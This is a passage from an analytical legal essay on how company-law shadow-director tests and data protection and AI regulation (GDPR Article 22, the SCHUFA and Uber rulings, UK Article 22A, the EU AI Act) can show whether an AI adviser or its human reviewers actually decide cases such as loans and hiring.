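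The liquidator also needed to establish when the entries in the loan accounts were made. Users had typed in the dates shown in the ledger, so he examined the metadata with help from the software provider, Sage. The metadata showed that all the disputed entries dated from before the company went into administration, so he could not have made them himself, contrary to one witness's claim.

In *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants*, decided on 28 August 2026, Mr Justice Fancourt had even less documentary evidence. The company managed residential property for an offshore entrepreneur. According to Solicitors Journal, Fancourt found no board meetings or documented decisions. The registered director testified that he signed what he was given and managed the construction work. Another man, the second defendant, chose which creditors to pay, instructed solicitors, dealt with employment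 contracts and eventually directed the company into liquidation.

Fancourt held that this man was a de facto director as well as a shadow director, because he had assumed responsibility for the company's affairs. The damages for letting it keep trading while insolvent came to more than £900,000.

The absence of minutes proved little on its own, since many small companies keep none. The finding rested largely on what the nominal director and other former staff said about who did what. Nobody cross-examined them, because the court had barred the defendants from defending the claim after serious failures to disclose documents, so only the judge tested their evidence by questioning them. A nominal director has a motive to say that someone else was in charge, because he may be liable himself. A defence barrister would probably have asked whether he had ever refused to sign, and whether the second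 defendant chose the creditors himself or passed on the offshore owner's choices.

Some of the evidence did not depend on these witnesses. The second defendant's declared salary was £12,000 a year, but a later redundancy claim listed it as £42,300. The company had also paid businesses near the couple's home and a consultancy that his wife nominally owned. Such records are harder to dispute, but they show more clearly who benefited than who made the decisions. *Cavendish* is therefore a good guide to what a court looks for, but it is less useful for judging how well that evidence survives a challenge.

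### The evidence courts use

Courts rely on much the same kinds of evidence for shadow and de facto directors, and each has its weaknesses:

- **Who originates decisions:** Emails, drafts and instructions to banks or solicitors can show where a decision began. But people often make important suggestions by telephone, and a manager or consultant may originate many proposals without being a director.
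- **Who can refuse:** Actual refusals are better evidence than a written right of veto that nobody has used. A few refusals do not disprove a habit of compliance, however, and blocking a decision is different from making it.
- **What the minutes show:** Minutes list who attended and what they resolved, but seldom who persuaded whom. Someone may have written them afterwards to suit a later dispute, or software may have generated them. Metadata can help to date them, but cannot show that a discussion took place.
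- **What happens in a dispute:** When an outsider and the appointed directors disagree, the result shows whose view prevails. A fully compliant board may never have such a dispute, and an outsider may win one as a lender, customer or shareholder.
- **Who controls money and information:** Choosing which creditors to pay is strong evidence, especially if the appointed directors never see the accounts. But a bookkeeper may make the payments while following someone else's priorities.
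- **What witnesses remember:** Staff can describe instructions that nobody wrote down. Their memories fade and they may want to shift the blame, which is why the judge in *Aston* preferred emails and minutes from the time.

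## Applying the company-law tests to an AI adviser

In May 2026 Andrew Bell used the Harold Ford Memorial Lecture at Melbourne Law School to ask whether an AI system could be a shadow director under Australian law. His short answer was no, because no statute treats AI as a person. A company can be a shadow director because Australian legislation gives it that status. Bell then asked why, if the rule exists to identify whoever has real influence over a company, the law should not hold an AI system with that influence to the standards it expects of directors.

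He left the question open, since a sitting judge may have to decide such points in court. But he noted that a system without legal personality could not be held liable, and that it is unclear whether the provider, the company using the system, or both should be liable instead. He also wondered whether it should matter that some companies modify a system and choose its data themselves, while others take what the provider supplies.

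### Liability and detection

Courts use the shadow-director rule to identify who has been making a company's decisions, so that they can hold that person liable.

Making the AI liable does not work, because a system owns nothing that it could contribute to an insolvent company's assets, and disqualifying it would be pointless if the company could install a similar one the next day. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* adds that an AI director would leave a gap in the criminal law, which often depends on an officer's state of mind. The article points out that Indian law already covers any person on whose "advice, directions or instructions" a board is accustomed to act, and argues that liability would fall on whoever configured the system, deployed it or habitually deferred to it. The quoted wording describes people who give advice, so it fits those who configure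 or deploy a system better than those who defer to it.

The rule is more promising as a way to detect who decides. In a passage that Vistra quotes, the question is "where, for some or all purposes, is the focus of effective decision-making?" The answer could be software, whatever its legal status.

The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Ho v Akai Pty Limited (in liquidation)* (2006) supports this approach. Akai Australia was an electronics distributor in financial trouble. In late 1999 its parent handed the management of the whole Akai group to a company in the Grande group. There was evidence that Akai Australia's directors then followed instructions from Grande's managers as a matter of course, "though not necessarily without disquiet". The judges reasoned that effective decision making lay outside the board, so the crucial question was where. They thought it might lie in a hierarchy,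 since the manager who dealt with Akai Australia reported to Grande's chief executive, Christopher Ho. They were deciding only whether the claim was arguable, so they made no final finding against anyone.

An assessor can take the same two steps. The first is to show that the organisation's reviewers do not decide, which requires no theory of AI personhood. The second is to trace the system's output back to the people behind it, such as the provider's engineers, the manager who set a threshold or the employee who wrote the prompts.

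Courts developed the company-law tests to decide who should pay, and some parts have little to do with influence. The majority in *Holland* accepted that one man made the decisions and still held that he was not a de facto director. An assessor therefore has to check how each element relates to influence before applying it to an AI adviser.

### When a score works as an instruction

Shadow directors usually tell a board what to do, whereas many AI systems only produce a number. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v BHP Billiton Limited* (2019), a tax case about a similarly worded test, Chief Justice Allsop explained that directions and instructions state what is to be done, while wishes state what someone desires. A system that only reports a 7% probability of default gives no direction or instruction and expresses no wish.

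An organisation can turn the number into an instruction. Suppose the lender refuses every applicant with a score above 5%. The score and the threshold together determine the outcome, so it matters who chose the threshold. People contributed to every decision if the committee picked 5% after working out how many bad loans the business could bear, but not if 5% was the supplier's default and nobody examined it.

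A threshold can also develop without anyone writing it down. If the committee approves nearly everyone at 4.9% and refuses nearly everyone with an otherwise similar file at 5.1%, it is treating the score as an instruction. Morritt's approach in *Deverell* suits such cases because he looked at what followed a communication and gave little weight to its label.

Rankings are harder to fit into the legal test. Suppose a system ranks 400 job applicants and a manager interviews the top 20. She may judge those 20 carefully, but nobody has judged the other 380, and she has not followed advice about any of them individually. In *Ho v Akai*, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that a shadow director's influence may be strategic and may consist of defining the context or conditions in which a company operates. A shortlist similarly defines the conditions in which the manager chooses, so an assessor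 who examines only the cases that reached a person will miss most of its effect.

A system may also settle cases by blocking them. According to Bar and Bench, the managing partner of Deep Knowledge Ventures said the firm would not make an investment decision without VITAL's sign-off. Arden's reasoning in *Smithton* suggests that someone who only gives or withholds permission is not usually a director. But if a system rejects an application and no person looks at it again, the system has made the whole decision. Software that also carries out its choice, for example by paying a supplier or cancelling an order before anyone intervenes, is more comparable to a de facto director.

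### The exception for professional advice

Only a person can rely on the exception for professional advice, so a supplier that might try to claim it by comparing its system to a solicitor would fail. Bell points out that the Australian rules on relying on experts similarly require the expert to be a person. The two also differ greatly in practice. A solicitor advises within a known field, can explain her reasoning and answers to a professional body. A general-purpose chatbot gives advice on contract law, the price of a factory and the choice of a new chief executive in the same confident tone.

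The company that supplies the system may have a better argument in Australia, where the exception also covers advice given as part of a business relationship.

For the purpose of detection, an assessor should drop the exception, because it protects professionals from liability and has no bearing on how much influence they have. A board that always follows its solicitor on points of law has let her decide those points, though this may be very sensible. The word "only" in the British exception is still useful, because it draws attention to advice that has spread beyond the adviser's competence. For example, the lender may have tested how well its system predicts default, then begun using the same score to choose which struggling borrowers get more time to pay.

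### Interest, intention and pressure

Bar and Bench argues that an AI system has no interest of its own and that any bias in its output comes from whoever built or trained it. An assessor does not need to settle whether this is true of every system, because under *Deverell* nobody has to prove that the adviser expected the board to comply.

An adviser's interests can count against a finding, as Apple's did in *Buzzle*. An AI system has no debt to call in, so nobody follows its advice as part of a bargain with it. If reviewers nearly always follow that advice, they may find it convincing, may have stopped checking it, may be reaching the same conclusions independently, or may be under pressure from someone else.

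The pressure to agree with the system may come from the reviewers' own managers. If agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a written justification and lowers the reviewer's productivity score, the reviewers are obeying their employer. The system's output still determines how cases are decided, because the managers have set up the process that way.

Influence does not require intention either. Bell cites an English judgment about directors who let themselves be "dominated, bamboozled or manipulated" by a colleague. He thinks AI's apparent self-confidence means it can bamboozle directors and, depending on the algorithm, manipulate them. He also quotes a commentator's warning that AI could break up groupthink around a dominant director, but that a new groupthink could then form in which directors defer to the AI.

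### The governing majority among many reviewers

A shadow director must control a governing majority of the board, which makes sense because boards decide by voting. But most people who review AI recommendations decide their cases alone, so each is in effect the whole board for those cases.

Counting reviewers can therefore mislead. Suppose ten reviewers handle 1,000 cases. Eight take 50 cases each and examine every one independently. The other two take 300 each and approve whatever the system recommends. Most reviewers exercise judgment, but the system's recommendations settle 600 of the 1,000 cases. An assessor should give more weight to how cases are distributed among reviewers than to how many reviewers there are.

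When several people review the same case, the assessor should look for what *Buzzle* calls "the real decision makers". If a supervisor signs whatever a junior reviewer sends up, the junior reviewer is the person to study. Members of a committee may disagree freely about an application and vote on it, but if all of them have read only the system's summary, none can correct an omission.

The assessor also has to depart from *Buzzle* by looking beyond the directors. In most organisations, the board never sees individual AI recommendations, so any habit of compliance will be among the staff. For this purpose, anyone who could have changed the outcome of a case counts as a decision maker, whatever their rank.

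### Control by a tool with an off switch

An advisory system may seem to lack the "potentiality to control" that *Buzzle* requires because, unlike Apple, it usually has no power to compel anyone, and the organisation can switch it off.

Like an AI adviser, a shadow director often has no legal power over the board. Directors can refuse an outsider's instructions, but the doctrine exists because some never do. An organisation that can switch off its AI system has formal authority over it, but it has real authority only if it could manage without the system.

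The lender's committee receives 1,000 recommendations a quarter. At 40 minutes a file, each of its four members would need about 667 hours a quarter, or 51 hours a week, to read every file. The committee could switch the system off, but it would soon have to switch it back on or stop lending. Dependence may also grow over time, since Bell warns that relying too heavily on AI could reduce directors' skill and expertise.

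*Buzzle* also requires evidence that the outsider used its power to control. An organisation that depends on its AI system may still reject the system's advice whenever that advice is poor. The same standard should apply to the people who can override the system. In *Hall*, a man's unused power to act did not make him a de facto director, and a committee's unused power to override is similarly weak evidence that the committee decides.

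### Deference as a policy

The most serious objection to these tests is that habitual compliance may be the right policy. Suppose the lender could establish the correct answer for 1,000 past applications, and found that the system had been right about 920 of them and the committee's unaided judgment about 850. They disagreed on 150 applications, and the system was right about 110 of those. Unless the committee can identify the 40 that the system got wrong, it will make the fewest mistakes by following the system every time, which would bring its override rate to zero.

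The committee might study these figures and adopt a standing policy of accepting the system's recommendations. Its members could then say they had decided the later cases in advance, just as a board that sets a credit limit does not decide again each time a clerk applies it. *Buzzle* supports this argument, because it treats directors who comply for the company's benefit as making their own decision.

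Justice Davies, dissenting in the *BHP Billiton* case, took a similar view of company policies. Two parent companies, one Australian and one foreign, ran their businesses as a single economic unit and jointly owned BMAG, a Swiss company that marketed their commodities. The tax authorities argued that BMAG was accustomed, or could reasonably be expected, to act on its parents' "directions, instructions or wishes". BMAG followed group-wide risk standards, but its board had considered and approved them first and could amend or revoke them at any time. The board had also rejected some recommendations and asked for revised ones. Davies concluded that adopting a policy after exercising independent judgment is not the same as acting on someone else's wishes.

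A policy of deference therefore remains a human decision only while people can review and revoke it. If they cannot find out how the policy is working or cannot abandon it, they are no longer choosing to defer.

People can make a binding decision, such as signing an irrevocable contract, without meeting this condition. A policy of deference needs it because the policy covers cases that nobody has seen yet and a system that its provider may change. If the committee tested one version and an update then misread the income of self-employed applicants, its members never decided to accept those errors. They can take responsibility for new circumstances only by looking at them.

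The condition may also be too easy to satisfy, because almost any policy is revocable on paper. Besides its right to revoke, BMAG's board could point to recommendations it had sent back. A reviewing committee also needs evidence that could change its mind, which may be hard to get. The lender learns whether approved borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Unless it approves a few applicants against the system's advice or finds outside data about those it refused, it can check only its approvals against outcomes.

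The majority disagreed with Davies. Allsop reasoned that a company that freely follows another's wishes because doing so serves its own interests is still following them. In 2020 the High Court of Australia dismissed the company's appeal, holding that the parents had influenced BMAG. It relied partly on the same group standards that Davies had treated as the board's own policy. It also held that a company is not under influence if it acts purely in its own interests and its actions happen to match another's wishes. But the judges stressed that the tax test concerns influence, and distinguished *Buzzle* because the shadow-director rules concern control. Their decision shows that a board can choose a policy, keep the power to revoke it and still act under someone else's influence, but it does not show that the parents controlled BMAG.

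The same description fits the lender. The committee has decided how the lender will decide loans, and the system's output determines each decision. The lender may be accurate if it tells its regulator that it follows the system as a matter of policy and monitors the results, but the policy does not make it true to tell applicants that a person considers every case. Whether directors may lawfully adopt such a policy for their own powers is a separate question. Ashour, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, suggests that a company's constitution could allow delegation to AI, while Bell finds no power to delegate to something that is not a person, and the law firm Simpson Grierson reads New Zealand law the same way.

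### Questions that evidence can answer

The table restates the legal elements as questions about an organisation's use of an AI adviser. No single answer is conclusive.

| Legal element | Question for the assessor | Answer that suggests the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| A person behind the instructions | Who configured the system, wrote its prompts and set its thresholds? | Nobody in the organisation knows |
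| Directions or instructions | Does the same score or recommendation lead to the same action, whatever else is in the file? | Nearly always |
| Influence over part of the business | Which cases does the system settle before a person sees them? | A large or important group of cases |
| Accustomed to act | How often, and for how long, have reviewers followed advice that they would not have reached themselves? | In most such cases, over a sustained period |
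| Acting in accordance with the advice | What would the reviewers have decided without it? | Often something different |
| Professional advice only | Has the organisation tested the system for every kind of decision in which it relies on it? | Reviewers also follow it on untested matters |
| Governing majority | Who could have changed the outcome of each case, and did they examine it? | Those who settle most cases rarely examine them |
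| Potential to control | Could the organisation work without the system, and has it tried? | It could not continue for long |
| Control put into practice | What happens when a reviewer disagrees with the system? | The reviewer gives way, or nobody ever disagrees |
| A director's functions | Does the system carry out its choices before a person can intervene? | Yes, in cases that matter |
| The board's own decision to comply | Who adopted the policy of deference, on what evidence, and what would lead them to revoke it? | Nobody adopted it, or nobody checks its results |

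## What data protection and AI law count as a human decision

Data protection law has dealt with automated decisions for decades, whereas company law has to be adapted to fit an AI adviser. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the EU's rule to a French law of 1978, under which a court decision assessing a person's behaviour could not rest solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive broadened the rule, and it became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

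Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

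These rules don't apply if a human made the decision, so organisations have a strong incentive to include one in the process. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole with guidelines requiring human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Rijo reports that the same guidelines treat Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone complains, and that the European Commission later tried to change this interpretation.

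### When the score is the decision: SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as an organisation might say that its AI only advises.

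In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was clearly automated. The remaining question was whether the score itself had a significant effect on OQ. The CJEU concluded that it did, because the German court had found that the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when a score is too low.

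The judges looked at how banks generally respond to low scores, not at whether a loan officer had looked at OQ's application. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on this finding about how banks behave. If lenders using another agency's scores lent to half of the people with low scores, the same calculation might not count as a decision.

The CJEU did not say what percentage counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, and the finding it relied on concerned only refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and 30 of every 100 with high scores after its staff have read the files. The score determines nearly all the outcomes in the first group, while staff judgment matters in the second, and an average across both groups would hide this difference.

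The CJEU was also worried about a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how the score was calculated. This argument is weaker when a lender runs its own scoring system, since the same organisation then has the information and makes the decision. The judges based their reasoning on situations with three parties, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to an adviser built in-house.

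In February 2025, according to Rijo, the CJEU held that an organisation must explain to people the procedure and principles it actually applied in their case. If the organisation considers these trade secrets, it must put that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer.

### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

In SCHUFA, the human and the scoring system belonged to different organisations. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered reviewers and systems within the same company in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

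BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts besides the software's findings. An assessor who read only the protocols would have concluded that people made the decision.

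The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court could point to no examples or figures of the risk team contacting a driver after an initial block and deciding the case based on that conversation. The lower court had found meaningful human intervention in the same system in 2021, as Fountain Court Chambers reported at the time.

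The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough. It therefore treated three decisions made under the same company procedure as automated and the fourth as human.

An interview is useful but limited evidence that a human made the decision. It can give an employee information that the software lacked and a chance to change the result, but the employee may still confirm whatever the software found. Uber's evidence would have been stronger if it had shown that some drivers kept their accounts after an interview.

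The three findings against Uber also depended on the court's view that Uber had not explained how the risk team influenced the decisions. The court did not establish that the team never thought about these drivers.

The rulings covered more than dismissals. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability scores among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions. Many companies would say that a fraud probability score only informs their staff. WageIndicator reports that Ola had to give its drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

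In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and had blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked on the case after more than 170 drivers complained, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In October the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and that no court had yet given a final ruling.

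If the authority is right about the facts, this case is easier than the one in 2023, because there was no review to evaluate. Timing also matters, because if software blocks a driver on Monday and a person reinstates them on Thursday, the driver has already lost three days' income.

### The UK standard: meaningful human involvement

On 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same wording.

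The reform changed the rules for automated decisions more than the test for what counts as one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026). A British organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. An organisation that wrongly believes its staff are deciding may therefore be breaking the law mainly by leaving out these safeguards.

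The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts two situations. In one, a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". In the other, the person simply applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a piece of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), expands this into five criteria. The reviewer should:

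- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria every time they decide about a person, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Spot checks are not enough, because if the lender's committee re-examines 50 of its 1,000 applications, only those 50 decisions can count as human through these checks.

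The draft also does not count work done before a case arises as meaningful involvement in the decision. It excludes people who design a system because they cannot alter the later outcome for a particular person. This leaves little room to argue that a committee with a policy of deferring to the AI has decided the later cases in advance, though Justice Davies's reasoning in *BHP Billiton* partly supports that argument.

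The ICO accepts that people can decide by setting a simple rule. If a shop chooses which payment cards to take, the software that rejects the others is only carrying out the shop's decision. But a lettings platform that analyses a person's rental history and behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive property is making a judgement about that person. People also chose the lender's rule of refusing anyone with a score above 5%, but the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, so the refusals would probably count as automated unless someone also considered each case.

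An organisation can make an earlier mistake by checking for human involvement in the wrong decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts arriving patients by urgency. If nobody reviews the sorting, the software alone decides who waits, even when a doctor later chooses each patient's treatment carefully.

The five criteria are still provisional. The ICO published them for consultation on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Regulations requiring that code came into force on 12 May, and in *Automated decision-making* (2026) Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year. But on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its AI and ADM guidance as "forthcoming". Article 22A is in force, so an assessor can rely on its wording,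 but should check for final guidance before treating the criteria as settled.

### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO had already tried out its approach on recruitment. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

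Most of the employers disagreed, arguing that the way they used their software made it a form of decision support. The software analysed written applications or skills tests and gave each candidate a "fit" score, based on weights the recruiter had set for qualities such as adaptability. Hiring managers were supposed to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates themselves.

But the ICO found that they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers gave priority to the highest-scoring candidates, and either rubber-stamped the rejection of the lowest-scoring or did not intervene.

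The ICO illustrates this with a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every score and every answer, and she has been trained to review them all. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

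Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 30 green, 50 amber and 120 red. The manager properly considers all the green candidates and 20 of the amber ones, then rejects everyone else after a glance. She has made 50 human decisions, and the tool has in effect made the other 150. If the employer asked how she chose the successful candidates, she could describe truthfully and in detail how she weighed their answers, but her account would not show how the other 150 were rejected.

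This split is especially unfair to good candidates whom the tool has misjudged. They most need someone to read their answers, but nobody does because they scored low. The ICO therefore expects an employer that relies on human involvement to provide it for every candidate, not just those who score well.

It contrasts this with a recruiter who also receives a ranking from an AI tool, but goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides about each person. The ICO regards these as human decisions, even though the software could be identical in both examples.

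A reviewer sometimes needs only a glance to check a rejection, for instance when a job requires a driving licence and the applicant has none. The ICO acknowledges that employers may use software to filter candidates by specific criteria set in advance. But nobody can check a low "fit" score at a glance, because it combines many judgements. The ICO does not specify how long a proper review should take, so an assessor has to work out what a reviewer would need to read to notice a mistake.

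Thirty employers are too few to establish how common the problem is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's own finding is more relevant to an assessor because it concerns employers who believed they were not automating decisions, whereas that 37% knew they were.

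The ICO does not require employers to read every application. They can either change their process to involve a person meaningfully in each decision, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

### The EU AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and has no case-by-case test of whether a human made the decision. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment or to assess people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". For example, the exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people does not qualify.

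Material influence is a much lower threshold than sole automation. The lender's committee might read every file, reject a fifth of the system's recommendations and easily satisfy Article 22. The system could still be high-risk, because it evaluates applicants and influences the committee's decisions.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. People may not use these abilities, just as they may not use the powers that Zheng and colleagues list, so compliance with Article 14 does not show that a person made the decision. Another article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

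The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. An assessor should check which dates are in force before treating Article 14 as a binding duty.

California's rules are closer to the British ones. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped this. A system that strongly influences an attentive reviewer therefore falls outside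 the final definition. Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027.

| Provision | What matters about the human's part | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is solely automated; a score can itself be the decision if others draw strongly on it | In force |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision | In force; detailed guidance still in draft when last reported |
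| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system materially influences decisions | Depends on the amended timetable |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people are able to understand, override and stop the system | Depends on the amended timetable |
| California's ADM rules | Whether a person analysed the output and other information, with authority to change the decision | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

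### One decision or a settled habit

The British and Californian tests apply to individual decisions, whereas the shadow-director test requires a habit. An employer makes an automated decision if it rejects even one candidate whom nobody has considered. A manager who has rubber-stamped 300 rejections still makes a human decision about the next candidate if she reads the application properly and is willing to depart from the score.

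The tests can also give different results for a careful reviewer. Suppose she studies every file, forms a view and agrees with the system 500 times in a row. Under the ICO's criteria, she has made 500 human decisions. If *Deverell* is read broadly, so that considered compliance still counts, the same record could suggest that she habitually follows the system. The reasoning in *Buzzle* is closer to data protection law, because it depends on why the directors complied.

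In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly considers a process equivalent to an automated one if automation bias leads the operator to accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. One example is a tool that Durham police used from 2017 to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS's practical advice, which is not an interpretation of the law, is to presume that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations. This is a sensible starting point for an assessor because the organisation is best placed to produce evidence against that presumption.

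Regulators and courts need patterns even when the legal test concerns a single decision, because nobody can observe whether a reviewer was thinking when she clicked "approve". The CJEU relied on what banks do in almost all cases. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. It warned that such decisions might count as solely automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). A high level of agreement was therefore a reason to ask for proof of review, but did not settle the matter alone. In company law, courts sometimes reason in the opposite direction, from the pattern to the single case, as Mr Justice Morgan did in *Instant Access*.

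Missing records also have different effects under data protection law and company law. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies, which is one reason Uber's thin explanation hurt it. A liquidator who alleges that someone was a shadow director must prove that the directors habitually followed that person's instructions, and missing minutes may defeat the claim unless the court draws an inference from their absence. If the lender's committee keeps no notes, it could fail to show a regulator that it made its own decisions, while a court applying the company-law standard might find too little evidence that it followed anyone else's.

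Data protection law also covers a narrower range of decisions, because these provisions apply only to decisions that significantly affect individuals. They would cover the lender's refusal of a personal loan, but generally not its refusal to lend to a large company, or a board's decision to buy a competitor because an AI adviser recommended it. For decisions outside their scope, an assessor has to rely instead on the questions about habit and influence.

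## Choosing which decisions to examine and what to record

An assessor has to settle what counts as a decision before judging habit and influence. The lender's minutes record one event for each loan, the committee's approval. By then, someone or something has already chosen what to predict about the applicant, which loans to offer and which facts to put in the summary.

### The stages of a decision

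Zheng and colleagues draw on a scheme from automation research by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An organisation can automate each step to a different degree. Assessing an AI adviser requires a slightly finer division, because the question, the options and the information may come from different sources.

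| Stage | The lender's version | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Predicting default, or predicting whether repayments would cause hardship | Who chose what the system predicts |
| Finding options | Granting or refusing, or also offering a smaller loan | Who listed the options, and what they left out |
| Selecting information | Choosing what goes in the summary of each application | What the reviewer could see, and what the summary omitted |
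| Recommending | Advising the committee to grant or refuse | Who or what produced the advice |
| Approving | Voting on the recommendation | Who could refuse it, and what they examined first |
| Carrying out | Paying the money or sending the refusal | Whether this waits for approval |

For each activity, Zheng and colleagues record who does the work and, separately, who has the authority to act on it. An assessor should also record who has changed the result in practice. At the lender, software may write the summaries while the credit manager has authority over what they contain. If the manager has never altered a summary or asked for a different one, the software probably controls that stage.

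The first stage is easy to overlook because it may have happened years earlier. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that authority often begins here, when need is turned into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. Suppose a health service wants to give extra help to the patients who need it most, and its software ranks them by the probable cost of their care. Someone who has rarely managed to see a doctor has cost very little, so the software may rank that person low, however ill they are. If managers chose this measure knowing its drawbacks, they decided what counts as need. But an employee may instead ask a general-purpose AI system for "the patients in greatest need" and leave it to work out what need means.

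### A careful choice from a poor shortlist

A manufacturer asks an AI system to find a new parts supplier. About 60 companies could do the work, and the system shortlists five. The purchasing committee visits all five factories, checks references and negotiates prices. It rejects the system's first choice and picks the third-ranked company, saving £200,000 a year. Another supplier would have saved £500,000, but the system left it out because it publishes no prices online.

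The committee examined the evidence, and its records show that it used its power to override the AI's recommendation. But the system had already ruled out the best result, so even careful review at the approval stage could not recover it.

An assessor can check whether the AI's shortlist leaves out good options by mixing a few discarded options with the shortlisted ones and asking someone who has not seen the shortlist to compare them. Finding a good option among the discards does not prove that the AI is the real decision maker, since a human assistant would also miss some. The committee is more likely to control the shortlist if it set the criteria itself and regularly reviews what the system excluded and why.

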